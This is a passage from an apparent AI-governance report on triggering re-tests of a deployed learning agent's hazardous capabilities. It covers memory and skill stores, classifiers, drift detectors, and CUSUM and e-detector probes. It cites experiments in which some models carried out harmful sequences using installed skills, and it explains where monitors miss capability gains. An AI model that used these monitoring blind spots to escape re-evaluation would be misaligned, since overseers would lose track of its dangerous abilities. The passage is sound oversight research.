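They then asked several models to carry out a harmful sequence with some of the flagged skills installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 began it in all 39 trials where the request was direct, Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when they had no skills installed. The skills created a possible route to harm, but whether a model took it depended on its propensity to refuse. Evaluators try to remove refusals in a capability test, so the result depends on whether the route exists.

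*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports a clearer effect. Attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on average when agents had a single skill, and about a third of the time when they had two skills that fitted together.

A store of $n$ entries has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the store roughly quadruples the pairs. The 651 skills above form about 46 million groups of three. Nobody can test every group, so evaluators should test the whole store plus a few smaller sets, as they do with tools.

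Memories can also combine in less obvious ways. A factual note on a company's network layout and a routine maintenance script that checks machines for an old software flaw might together shorten an attack on that company, but a general cyber test on a practice network would show little change.

### A classifier for hazardous subjects

A developer could also run each new entry through a classifier that estimates whether it concerns a hazardous subject, such as exploiting software flaws or working with dangerous pathogens. The developer would repeat the hazardous capability tests after a certain number of flagged entries, or after one with a very high score. This method can distinguish an exploit from a spreadsheet macro, which a plain count of entries cannot do.

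Experience with scanners for malicious skills suggests that such a classifier would raise many false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that a scanner initially flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000. Many were harmless but did risky-looking things, such as downloading and running an installer, so people still had to review the flagged skills. According to *Context Matters* (2026), 46.8% of skills are reported as suspicious on one marketplace, 23% on another and 6% on a third. Some of that variation may reflect real differences, but it makes a common alarm level hard to choose. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) notes that the same ability can be legitimate or unacceptable depending on who wrote the skill and what authority the agent has.

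Those scanners look for malicious entries, which are not always the ones that raise a hazardous capability. A well-meant lesson in virology could raise one, while a crude password stealer might add nothing to what a strong model can already do. But when the target is rare, either kind of scanner can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose agents save 100,000 entries a week and 50 of them add to a hazardous skill. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 45 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. A developer could not run a full test after every flag, but it could reserve the quick check for flagged entries that are new, imported or already in successful use.

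The classifier would miss lessons about general skills because they don't mention hacking. An agent might learn to keep better notes during a long task, or to find out why its code failed, and both skills would help it in a cyber test.

### Checking what the store has added

Each signal fails in a different way, so the quick check should measure the store's effect directly. The evaluator runs the agent on the same short set of tasks with its current store, with the store it had at the last full test, and with an empty one. This comparison is possible because the weights stay fixed and a store is easy to copy or remove.

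The average score isn't enough to show how memory affects an agent. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate the tasks that an agent can do only with memory from those it can do only without it. They retested ReasoningBank with a newer model on eight sets of tasks, and the average score rose only from 79.5 to 81.7. They also examined 355 cases, across five memory systems, in which an agent using memory failed a task it had solved three times without it. A language model that compared the runs traced 52% of these failures to a memory entry the agent had followed, most often one that was wrong.

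A safety assessment should count the tasks an agent gains through memory without subtracting the ones it loses. In the earlier cyber test of 100 tasks, the threshold was 50 and the agent solved 30 at release, a margin of 20. Suppose its memory now lets it solve ten more tasks but makes it fail eight of the old ones. Its score rises to 32, leaving an apparent margin of 18. But a user who can turn memory off can get the agent to solve 40 different tasks in all, so the real margin is ten. A rule to retest when half the margin is gone would therefore trigger a test if it used the combined count, but not if it used the average score.

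Some of these changes are due to chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before, so evaluators need to run each task several times to separate learning from chance. None of these experiments measured a hazardous capability over months of real use. The evidence against counting entries is fairly strong, but the case for using content and reuse to predict gains in hazardous capabilities still rests on analogy with ordinary tasks.

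### Limits on reading users' memories

Memory stores hold medical questions, business plans and source code, and users may have agreed to memory only because they expected nobody to read it. Some companies will keep the store on their own servers. A developer can often count entries without seeing them, but novelty scores, reuse analysis and classifiers all require the text or detailed logs, so more informative signals tend to intrude more on users' privacy.

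Running the classifier where the store is kept, and sending back only the number of flagged entries, would reduce the intrusion. Even that number could expose a customer, since a flag suggests that they work on something sensitive. Randomised response, a survey method, gives stronger protection. Each store would return a yes or no for whether it has any flagged entries, and that answer would be correct with a probability of 75% and reversed otherwise, so no single answer would be strong evidence about a customer.

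The drawback is that random noise makes rare cases hard to detect. With 10,000 stores and no flagged entries, the developer would expect 2,500 false "yes" answers, give or take about 43. If 100 stores contained flagged entries, the expected number of "yes" answers would rise only to 2,550. That increase of 50 is barely more than ordinary variation, and the developer still wouldn't know which stores to test.

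A full test is harder to make private, because evaluators need a copy of the agent with its memories. The developer could ask for volunteers or use agents that its own staff have worked with for months, but neither group is likely to include someone quietly building up a dangerous skill. Customers who keep their own stores could run a standard test themselves and report the score, if the developer is willing to share it with them. The developer probably should not share tests for biological weapons, because the questions themselves are sensitive.

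## Why drift detectors built to catch failing models can miss improving ones

Companies that run machine-learning systems already monitor them for change, mainly because models often get worse in use. A program that flags fraudulent payments, for example, loses accuracy when criminals change their methods. Engineers watch for such losses with drift detectors, some of which need so little computing that they can run after every prediction. Many standard detectors don't respond to improvement at all. This limits their use as reassessment triggers, because a hazardous capability test can go out of date when a system gets better at something.

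### What drift means

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that picks out relevant property news for someone looking for a flat. In input drift, the program's inputs change, perhaps because a new editor changes the writing style, but news about flats is still relevant. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs. For example, if the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become the relevant ones, even if the same articles keep arriving.

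Detectors can spot input drift from the inputs alone. They usually need feedback on whether the model's answers were right to detect concept drift, because it may not show in the inputs. Concept drift typically lowers the model's accuracy.

In both cases the world changes and the program stays the same. For a system that learns after release, it can be the other way round. If $f$ is the model, $X$ an input and $Y$ the correct output, the error rate is

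$$e = P\big(f(X) \neq Y\big)$$

The error rate $e$ can change because users ask for different things, because the right answers change, or because the model $f$ changes. When an assistant like Barez's CodeBot learns to exploit software flaws, only $f$ has to change, and $e$ goes down.

### Detectors that count errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is one of the simplest detectors. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for models that keep training on a stream of examples. After task $i$, it updates the model's error rate so far, $p_i$, and the standard deviation of that rate:

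$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It also stores $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ when their sum was lowest. DDM signals a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and drift when it reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

Suppose an agent makes errors on 20% of its first 1,000 tasks, learns something useful, and makes errors on 5% of the next 1,000.

| | After 1,000 tasks | After 2,000 tasks |
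|---|---|---|
| Errors so far | 200 | 250 |
| $p_i$ | 20% | 12.5% |
| $s_i$ | 1.26 points | 0.74 points |
| $p_i + s_i$ | 21.3% | 13.2% |
| Level at which DDM declares drift | 23.8% | 14.7% |

The agent now makes a quarter as many errors as the version that evaluators tested, but DDM has not signaled drift. It has also recorded a new minimum, so the improved performance has become the baseline. If the agent then lost what it had learned and went back to the tested version's 20% error rate, DDM would signal drift after about 510 more tasks.

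Gama and colleagues' 2004 paper starts from the theoretical result that a learner's error rate falls as it learns from more examples, provided the problem stays the same. DDM is therefore designed to treat falling error as normal. The method works well for its original purpose. In one experiment, the correct labels suddenly reversed, and a neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. On census data collected at a single point in time, where nothing should drift, DDM never raised an alarm.

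The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) looks at the number of tasks between one error and the next. It tracks the running average of this distance, $p'_i$, and its standard deviation, $s'_i$. The documentation page scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* gives the rule for declaring drift:

$$\frac{p'_i + 2s'_i}{p'_{\max} + 2s'_{\max}} < 0.9$$

EDDM raises an alarm only when errors become more frequent. In the example, the average distance between errors grows from five tasks to eight. EDDM keeps recording new maxima, so the ratio stays close to one and it raises no alarm.

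Other detectors also look for worsening performance. *Beta Distribution Drift Detection* (2018) looks for batches with a significantly higher error rate than earlier ones. In *Learning with Online Drift Detection*, Frías Blanco, del Campo Ávila and colleagues describe the widely used strategy as monitoring a performance measure and adapting the model if performance drops.

Error counts can also miss changes that don't affect the total. Lu, Lu and colleagues write in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* that detectors based on error rates often fail in the early stages of drift, when the data have changed but the error rate hasn't. They use the model's uncertainty as the signal instead. A similar signal might help detect improvement, since the probability a model assigns to the right answer could rise from 5% to 40% before the model ever gives that answer.

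### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does respond to improvement. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that engineers would not have to guess in advance how quickly things might change. It keeps a window $W$ of recent results and compares the average of an older part, $W_0$, with the average of a newer part, $W_1$, for different ways of dividing the window. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part. The survey by Gama and colleagues gives the limit as

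$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{2}{1/|W_0| + 1/|W_1|}$$

where $\delta$ controls the false alarm rate. With 1,000 tasks in each part and the survey's suggested $\delta$ of 0.2, the limit is 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. (Some versions use half this $m$, which raises it to about 10 points.) The agent's error rate fell by 15 points, so ADWIN would notice.

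ADWIN would then drop the first 1,000 results, and the 5% error rate would become the baseline. Resetting the baseline does no harm if every alarm leads to a full hazardous capability test. But if the developer retests only when accuracy is at least 10 points higher after ADWIN's cut than before it, a series of well-spaced four-point gains could pass without a retest. Small updates can go untested in the same way when a developer compares each version only with the one before.

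### What software libraries report

A newly installed drift detector usually has its library's default settings, which vary. The table is for a detector that receives a 1 for each error and a 0 for each success.

| Detector and library | Default behaviour | Reports improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| EDDM in scikit-multiflow and Menelaus | Alarm when errors come closer together | No |
| Page–Hinkley in Menelaus | Alarm when the monitored number rises | No |
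| HDDM_A in scikit-multiflow | Alarm when the average rises or falls | Yes |
| ADWIN in Menelaus | Alarm when two parts of the window differ | Yes |

Page–Hinkley is a variant of CUSUM, a test that accumulates small deviations. Its default setting in Menelaus, `direction='positive'`, detects increases in the monitored number, whether or not they are welcome. If an engineer monitored successes instead of errors, the same default would detect improvements and miss failures.

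By default, HDDM_A monitors for both improvement and decline, but scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A* lists only three outputs: stable, warning and drift. An operations team that sees "drift" still has to work out whether the system got better or worse, and a team responsible for reliability may well close the ticket once it finds that accuracy went up.

### Comparing old and new data

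Two-sample tests compare a sample from the time of the last capability test with a recent one and estimate how likely such a difference would be if both came from the same distribution. They can be run without knowing which answers were right.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions on image classifiers. The best one works as follows:

1. Run the old and new images through the classifier and record the probability it gives to each possible label.
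2. For each label, draw up the cumulative distribution of those probabilities for the old images and for the new ones.
3. Find the largest gap between the two curves, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, and calculate its p-value.
4. Declare a shift if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted false alarm rate and $K$ the number of labels. Dividing by $K$ compensates for running $K$ tests.

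This method detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, those rates fell to 25% and 66%. Hazardous work will usually make up far less than a tenth of a system's traffic.

Two-sample tests check for a difference in any direction, so an improvement can trigger them, as can many changes that don't matter. For example, the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are supposed to be alike, but Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between them that was real but harmless to the classifier. They traced it partly to the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set.

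Drift tests on live inputs detect changes in what users ask for, rather than in what a learning system can do. If a coding assistant gains a thousand customers who write in Rust, a test on its inputs will detect drift even if the assistant has learned nothing. If it learns a new attack technique while its customers keep asking the usual questions, the same test will find nothing. Testing live outputs only partly solves this, because outputs also change when users ask for different things. To isolate changes in the system, the developer has to give the same tasks to the previously tested version and the current one.

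Rabanser and colleagues also tried to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, then obtained correct labels for the images it most confidently classified as new. If the original model did badly on those images, the researchers considered the shift harmful. This method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than checking the whole sample.

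A developer could adapt the idea to look for new skills by training a classifier to distinguish transcripts of the old and current versions attempting the same tasks. Security specialists would then read the transcripts it rates most typical of the current version. Most would probably show changes in style rather than skill, but the specialists would have to read only 50 transcripts instead of 50,000.

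### Harmful-shift testing

False alarms over harmless changes waste resources, so some researchers have designed tests to ignore such changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when a shift significantly worsens the model's performance. They use "risk" to mean average loss, which equals the error rate if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

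Let $R_S$ be the risk on the original data, $R_T$ the risk in deployment, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The test chooses between

$$H_0: R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: R_T > R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Neither risk is known exactly, so the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the old risk, $R_S$, from a fixed sample, and a lower confidence bound on the new risk, $R_T$, which it updates as results come in. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on $R_T$ exceeds the upper bound on $R_S$ plus the tolerance. If a model had a 20% error rate on the original sample, with 2.5 points of uncertainty, the upper bound would be 22.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the method would raise an alarm when the lower bound on the new error rate exceeded 27.5%.

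The developer can check the result after every task for as long as it likes, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen $\delta$. By contrast, an ordinary 10% test has a 10% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once, and each further check as the data grows adds another chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in simulations that its cumulative false alarm rate soon passes 10%.

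Their method also distinguished between shifts that people would find hard to rank by harm just by looking. Among several distortions of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed their network, although it looks like the mildest distortion.

Any fall in risk belongs to $H_0$, and Podkopaev and Ramdas class it as benign. Suppose an agent's error rate on exploit tasks falls from 90% to 40%, so its success rate rises from 10% to 60%. That rise could easily cross a threshold, but it counts as harmless under the test, which is designed not to flag it. "Harmful" here means harmful to accuracy, which is the right meaning for most users of a classifier.

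Later methods keep this definition. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method that looks for increases in expected loss and detects larger ones sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that degrades performance excessively.

### Learning that never reaches the detector

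Setting a drift detector to flag improvement instead of decline won't help if the data it receives don't show what the system has learned. This can easily happen when an agent's weights are fixed but its memory store grows.

Suppose a user asks the agent in March why a server keeps crashing, then sends the same message in September. By then, the memory system adds a page of notes on similar crashes to the agent's instructions, and the answer is much better. A monitor that records only the user's message finds no change in the input. One that records the full instructions, including the retrieved notes, detects input drift, which an engineer might attribute to the users. Recording the message and the notes separately would solve both problems. A monitor that checks the version number or the weights also finds no change, and neither does a weekly health check that sends test questions to the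 model without its memory system. Health checks should run with the memory system attached.

DDM, EDDM and harmful-shift testing all require labels showing whether the system succeeded. These are harder to get for hazardous tasks than for ordinary programming, where tests show whether the code passes. A user who asks for an exploit rarely reports whether it worked, and a specialist would need hours to judge a laboratory protocol. Refusals also hide learning, because an agent that declines every request for an exploit has a recorded success rate of zero.

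### Changing direction and baseline

DDM can detect improvements with almost no modification. If the engineer feeds it successes in place of errors, it raises an alarm when successes become more frequent. In the earlier example, where the success rate was 80% over the first 1,000 tasks and then rose to 95%, the reversed detector would declare drift after about 220 tasks at the new rate. Its stored minimum also stays near the original level while the success rate rises.

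A developer that cares about reliability should run both versions of the detector, one that flags falls in accuracy and one that flags rises. The two alarms should go to different people, because a fall calls for repairs and a rise may call for a hazardous capability test.

Freezing the baseline prevents the system from absorbing gains into it. The developer uses the results of the last full test as the baseline for new results and replaces them only after another full test. Harmful-shift testing already has a fixed baseline, but it detects declines in performance rather than gains. ADWIN detects both but updates its baseline as new data arrive.

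Developers can easily adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to detect improvement in hazardous capabilities because it works with any bounded loss. They can define the loss as 1 when the system succeeds at a hazardous task and 0 when it fails. "Risk" then means the hazardous success rate, and the method still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The tolerance has to fit inside the safety margin, though. Suppose the capability threshold is a 50% success rate on a cyber test, the system scored 30% at release, and the developer wants a retest after a rise of 10 points. The simplest 95% bound, Hoeffding's, adds $\sqrt{\ln 20 / 2n}$ to the release score when it rests on $n$ attempts:

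| Attempts at release | Uncertainty | Level that the new lower bound must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 43.9% |

With 100 attempts, the alarm level is above the capability threshold. Tighter bounds would help, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found some that performed considerably better. But the test would still require strong evidence of a rise before raising an alarm, which is the wrong burden of proof when the margin is small. A more cautious rule would trigger a retest as soon as the upper bound on the current success rate passed 40%. If the success rate had not changed, 100 new attempts would give an upper bound of about 42%, triggering a needless retest. The developer could avoid this by running 1,000 attempts, which would lower the bound to about 34%.

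Averaging over the whole deployment also delays detection. When performance drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since monitoring began. If the hazardous success rate is 30% for 9,000 attempts and 60% for the next 1,000, that average is only 33%. They mention the standard remedy of starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ observations, or 1,000 if $\delta$ is 0.001. However, false alarms will eventually occur, whereas the original test guarantees a low probability of ever raising one.

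### Monitoring by domain

A detector that responds to improvement will go off constantly if it monitors a learning system's overall success rate, because developers let the system learn in order to improve that rate. The overall rate, like average training loss, can also hide gains in a rare hazardous skill. Suppose the earlier coding assistant, which spends 0.1% of its work on exploiting software flaws, succeeds at 80% of its tasks overall. If its success rate on exploits rises from 10% to 60%, its overall rate rises by 0.05 percentage points. The developer would need about 11.5 million tasks from before the change and as many from after it for that rise to exceed three standard errors. If the developer looked at exploit tasks alone, it would need roughly a dozen from each period, which would take about 12,000 tasks per period to collect.

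So the developer should run a separate detector for each hazardous field, and for a few general skills that could transfer to them, such as debugging. The survey by Gama and colleagues notes that drift often affects only part of the data, as when spammers adopt one new phrase, and that some models can then be repaired by updating only the affected part. Running 20 detectors gives more false alarms than running one. The correction that Rabanser and colleagues used would set each detector's false alarm rate at 0.25% to keep the total below 5%, and they were surprised by how little such a strict correction reduced detection.

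Separate detectors also reduce the effect of a changing task mix, which can raise the overall success rate when users bring easier work. But they don't supply the missing labels, so if real users send few hazardous tasks, or the system refuses them, the developer has to give the system such tasks directly.

### Drift bounds and the choice of a distance

In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes a drift bound, a rule that would require a deployed model to stay within "some measurable distance" of its tested state. The tested state serves as a frozen baseline, but the article doesn't specify how to measure the distance from it. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) also call for renewing evidence about deployed systems over time and setting decision thresholds in advance, but they don't specify the thresholds.

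An agent that learns through its memory can change while its weights stay the same, so it seems better to measure distance between outputs than between weights. The developer would keep a copy of the tested system, including its memory store, give the copy and the current system the same fixed set of prompts, and compare their outputs.

The KS statistic works if each answer can be reduced to one number, such as a score. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Rabanser and colleagues also tried, handles many dimensions at once by representing each answer as a vector and measuring how far apart the two sets of vectors are. Both methods need only samples of answers, but neither shows whether the system improved. Only paired measurements of the distance and the full test score could establish how a KS or MMD distance between ordinary answers relates to the number of tasks solved on a cyber test.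 Rabanser and colleagues, and Podkopaev and Ramdas, validated their detectors against simulated shifts and losses of accuracy.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence allows a firmer connection. Let $q_0(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the tested system gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $q_t(a \mid x)$ the probability that the current system does. Averaged over a set of prompts $Q$, the divergence is

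$$D_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q}\sum_a q_t(a \mid x)\,\ln\frac{q_t(a \mid x)}{q_0(a \mid x)}$$

The divergence between the old and current systems grows quickly when the current one often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. But it doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. If the chance of a working exploit rises from 1% to 10%, the divergence due to that change is 0.14. If the chance that an answer opens with a greeting rises from 50% to 90%, it is 0.37, more than twice as much.

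A result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much capability can change within a given divergence. If $Q$ consists of hazardous tasks, and $S_0$ and $S_t$ are the old and current success rates on them, then

$$|S_t - S_0| \le \sqrt{D_t / 2}$$

To guarantee a change of no more than 10 points, the developer would set the limit at $D_t = 0.02$. The guarantee would hold at least for those tasks and that way of prompting, but the limit is far too strict to use. The change in greetings alone would exceed it 18 times over. Divergence also adds up along an answer, so an agent that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt could drift by only 0.000002 per token on average before the trigger fired, and almost any learning would exceed that.

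The developer could avoid these false alarms by ignoring the wording and comparing only whether each attempt succeeded. But the distance would then be the change in the success rate on hazardous tasks, which the developer can measure only by running those tasks again.

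## Repeated probes and tests for a change in their scores

A developer can't run full hazardous capability tests every day, but it can run a probe, a short test whose score stands in for the full test's score. Suppose a coding agent's daily probe is 50 small, harmless security exercises drawn from a large pool, and the version that last had the full test solves 30% of them. Statisticians largely worked out decades ago how to tell a real rise in such a score from luck, but it is much harder to find harmless exercises whose pass rate rises along with the hazardous capability.

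### Testing for significance every day

Testing each day's score for a significant rise leads to frequent false alarms. With a 30% pass rate, 21 or more passes out of 50 are significant at the 5% level. An unchanged agent gets that many on 4.8% of days, so the developer has about an even chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and a 77% chance within 30 days. If the developer tests the running total each day instead, false alarms still accumulate, and old results dilute new ones.

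The developer could wait for at least 24 passes instead, which would cut false alarms to about one every 180 days. But an agent whose true pass rate has risen to 40% gets at least 24 passes on only 16% of days, so detection would take more than six days on average. Detecting a rise to 35% would take about 25 days. This rule also judges each day's score separately, so scores of 21, 22 and 23 on three consecutive days would not trigger a retest, even though together they would strongly suggest a rise.

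### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one day to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The developer chooses the baseline pass rate, $p_0$, and the higher pass rate it wants to detect, $p_1$. After each item, it updates a running total:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(x_t \mid p_1)}{P(x_t \mid p_0)}\right)$$

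Here $x_t$ is the result of item $t$, either a pass or a fail. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is above 1 if the result is more likely at the higher pass rate. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Because $S_t$ can't fall below zero, a long run of poor results doesn't build up a deficit that later improvement would have to cancel.

For a rise from 30% to 40%, a correct answer adds $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$ and a wrong one subtracts 0.154. A typical day at the old rate, with 15 passes and 35 failures, lowers the total by about 1.1, so it usually stays near zero. A typical day at the new rate, with 20 passes and 30 failures, raises it by about 1.1. The mean gain per item after the change is

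$$0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 = 0.0226$$

The threshold $h$ sets how often false alarms occur. If nothing changes, the average number of items before an alarm, called the average run length, is at least $e^h$. With $h = 9.2$, that is at least about 10,000 items, or 200 days. The detection delay is about $9.2/0.0226 \approx 410$ items, or eight days.

This guarantee is very conservative. By a standard approximation, the actual average run length in the example is around half a million items. A developer that trusts its baseline could lower $h$ to about 5.2, which would reduce the actual average run length to roughly 10,000 items and the detection delay to about 200 items, or four days. A rise to 35% would then take about 13 days to detect, half as long as with the 24-pass rule, with about the same rate of false alarms.

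### Small and slow rises

The detection delay depends heavily on the size of the rise. In the table, the detector stays set for 40%, with $h = 9.2$ and 50 items a day.

| New pass rate | Mean change in $S$ per item | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.008 | 210 days |
| 35% | +0.0005 | 38 days |
| 40% | +0.023 | 8 days |
| 60% | +0.111 | 2 days |

At pass rates below 34.9%, the total tends to fall, so only a chance run of passes can set off the alarm. Setting the detector for 35% instead would shorten the delay in detecting a rise to 35% only slightly, from 38 days to about 32. The delay stays long because halving the rise cuts the evidence from each item to about a quarter.

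Gradual learning takes longer to detect than a sudden rise of the same size. In the earlier example, with a margin of 20 tasks and growth of two tasks a week, the trigger had to fire within three weeks. Suppose the probe's pass rate also rises by two points a week. With 50 items a day and the detector set for 40%, the total doesn't start to climb steadily until the pass rate reaches 34.9%, which takes two and a half weeks. The alarm then comes too late, after four to five weeks. With 200 items a day and the detector set for 35%, the alarm comes after about three weeks. But at that rate, the guaranteed 10,000 items between false alarms cover only 50 days.

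A baseline that moves with the system would make slow rises even harder to detect. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that stored one another's answers in memory. An alarm went off when the group's behaviour moved too far from its average over a reference period. When that period was fixed early in the simulation, ordinary learning caused repeated alarms. A moving reference period of 200 rounds avoided most of them. It also detected an agent that switched to a useless stock answer over ten rounds, but largely missed one that made the same switch over 800 rounds.

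Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. The choice seems fairly easy for reassessment triggers, because ordinary learning can make a system dangerous, so an alarm caused by learning isn't necessarily false. This is another reason to freeze the baseline between full tests.

### Monitoring 20 probes at once

A developer will probably want separate probes for several hazardous fields. If it runs 20 CUSUM detectors with the same threshold $h$, the guaranteed time to the first false alarm drops from 200 days to 10. To restore the 200 days, the developer must add $\ln 20 \approx 3$ to $h$, which lengthens the detection delay from about 410 items (eight days) to 540 (11 days).

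That is a small drawback, but it assumes 50 items a day for every probe, or 1,000 in total. If the developer split 50 items a day among the 20 probes, each would get two or three, and detecting a rise to 40% on one of them would take about seven months.

### The best possible trade-off

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any detector can respond. If a detector has an average run length of at least $\gamma$, and false alarms are rare, its worst-case average delay can't be much shorter than

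$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

where $I$ is the mean gain per item after the change, 0.0226 in the example. The worst case is a change that arrives when earlier results have left the detector as far as possible from an alarm. CUSUM reaches this limit when $\gamma$ is large. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. As Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo explain in *E-detectors* (2022), the result requires both distributions to be known.

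Because the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed run length, a developer can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. Making the guaranteed run length ten times longer adds $\ln 10 / 0.0226 \approx 102$ items to the delay, or about two days. If the rise is half as large, the delay grows by more than three weeks, even after the developer retunes the test.

Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian version starts from a probability $\rho$ that the change happens just before any given item, if it hasn't happened already. The odds that it has happened after item $t$ are

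$$O_t = \frac{O_{t-1} + \rho}{1 - \rho}\, L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio for that item, and the developer retests when the odds pass a chosen limit. If $\rho$ is right, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. Nobody knows the right $\rho$ for a deployed agent, but a developer could raise it for a week after the agent imports a set of security skills. CUSUM has no natural place for that kind of information.

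### E-detectors

The calculations so far treat the exercises as independent, each with the same 30% chance of a pass. Real exercises vary in difficulty, and one result may affect the next. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model's interactions as a dependent sequence, because earlier outputs affect users, tools and stored context.

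E-detectors keep the guarantee on false alarms under weaker assumptions. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a non-negative quantity $M_t$ whose expected value when monitoring stops, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations made by then, whatever rule decides when to stop. If the developer raises the alarm when $M_t$ reaches 10,000, the expected wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 observations.

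One can build an e-detector from imaginary bets. Before every item, someone places a new one-dollar bet that the agent's pass rate has risen, and leaves all the earlier bets running. Each item multiplies every running bet by

$$L_t = 1 + \lambda(x_t - 0.3)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With $\lambda = 0.476$, a pass multiplies the bets by 1.333 and a fail by 0.857. These are exactly the likelihood ratios in the CUSUM example. On average the bets can't grow as long as the chance of a pass, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 30%. The guarantee of 10,000 items therefore survives differences in difficulty and dependence between results, provided this condition holds.

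CUSUM tracks the largest bet, while the related Shiryaev–Roberts method tracks the sum of all the bets. The sum is never smaller than the largest bet, so it reaches the threshold of 10,000 at the same time or sooner. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the developer can't model the unchanged system well enough to calculate a lower threshold.

One demonstration of the method tested for improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using its point margins from 2010 to 2018. The detector was set to find a change from an average margin of −1 or lower to one above 1, with an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. It signalled a change during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The only assumption about the scores was that no margin exceeded 80 points.

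A developer usually doesn't know how large a rise to expect. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the developer can average three that are set for rises to 35%, 40% and 60%. In the worst case, one of the three must reach 30,000 on its own, which adds about 49 items to the delay for a rise to 40%. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey, notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and on how far apart the old and new distributions are. Averaging also works across 20 probes, and if many of their scores rise together, the alarm comes sooner than with 20 separate limits.

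### Reused, learned and saturated items

Reusing the same exercises can break even an e-detector's guarantee. Suppose the developer gives the agent the same 50 exercises every day, its answers hardly vary, and the baseline pass rate of 30% comes from a larger pool of exercises. If the agent happens to pass 20 of the 50, CUSUM will raise an alarm after about eight days although the agent hasn't changed. More than one in five randomly chosen sets would contain at least 18 exercises that the agent passes, enough to cause a false alarm eventually. Once the agent has passed an exercise, its chance of passing it again is far above 30%, so the e-detector's condition fails too.

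The developer can avoid this by generating new exercises from templates, with different code and different flaws each day. If it has to reuse exercises, it should keep a separate baseline for each one, measured by running the last fully tested version on that exercise many times.

The agent may also learn the exercises. If it saves a note on how it solved one, or if the developer trains on the transcripts, its score can rise without any wider gain in skill. The developer should therefore run probes, like full tests, on a copy of the agent with learning switched off, and keep the transcripts out of the training data.

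Scores also saturate. Suppose the agent improves enough to raise its pass rate on medium exercises from 30% to 40%. If the odds of passing easy exercises rise by the same proportion, a 95% pass rate goes up only to 96.7%. Detecting that smaller rise takes about 2,600 exercises, compared with 410 for the medium ones. The best exercises are those the agent passes roughly a third to two thirds of the time, so the developer needs to replace exercises that become too easy as the agent improves. Each new set needs its own baseline from the last fully tested version of the agent.

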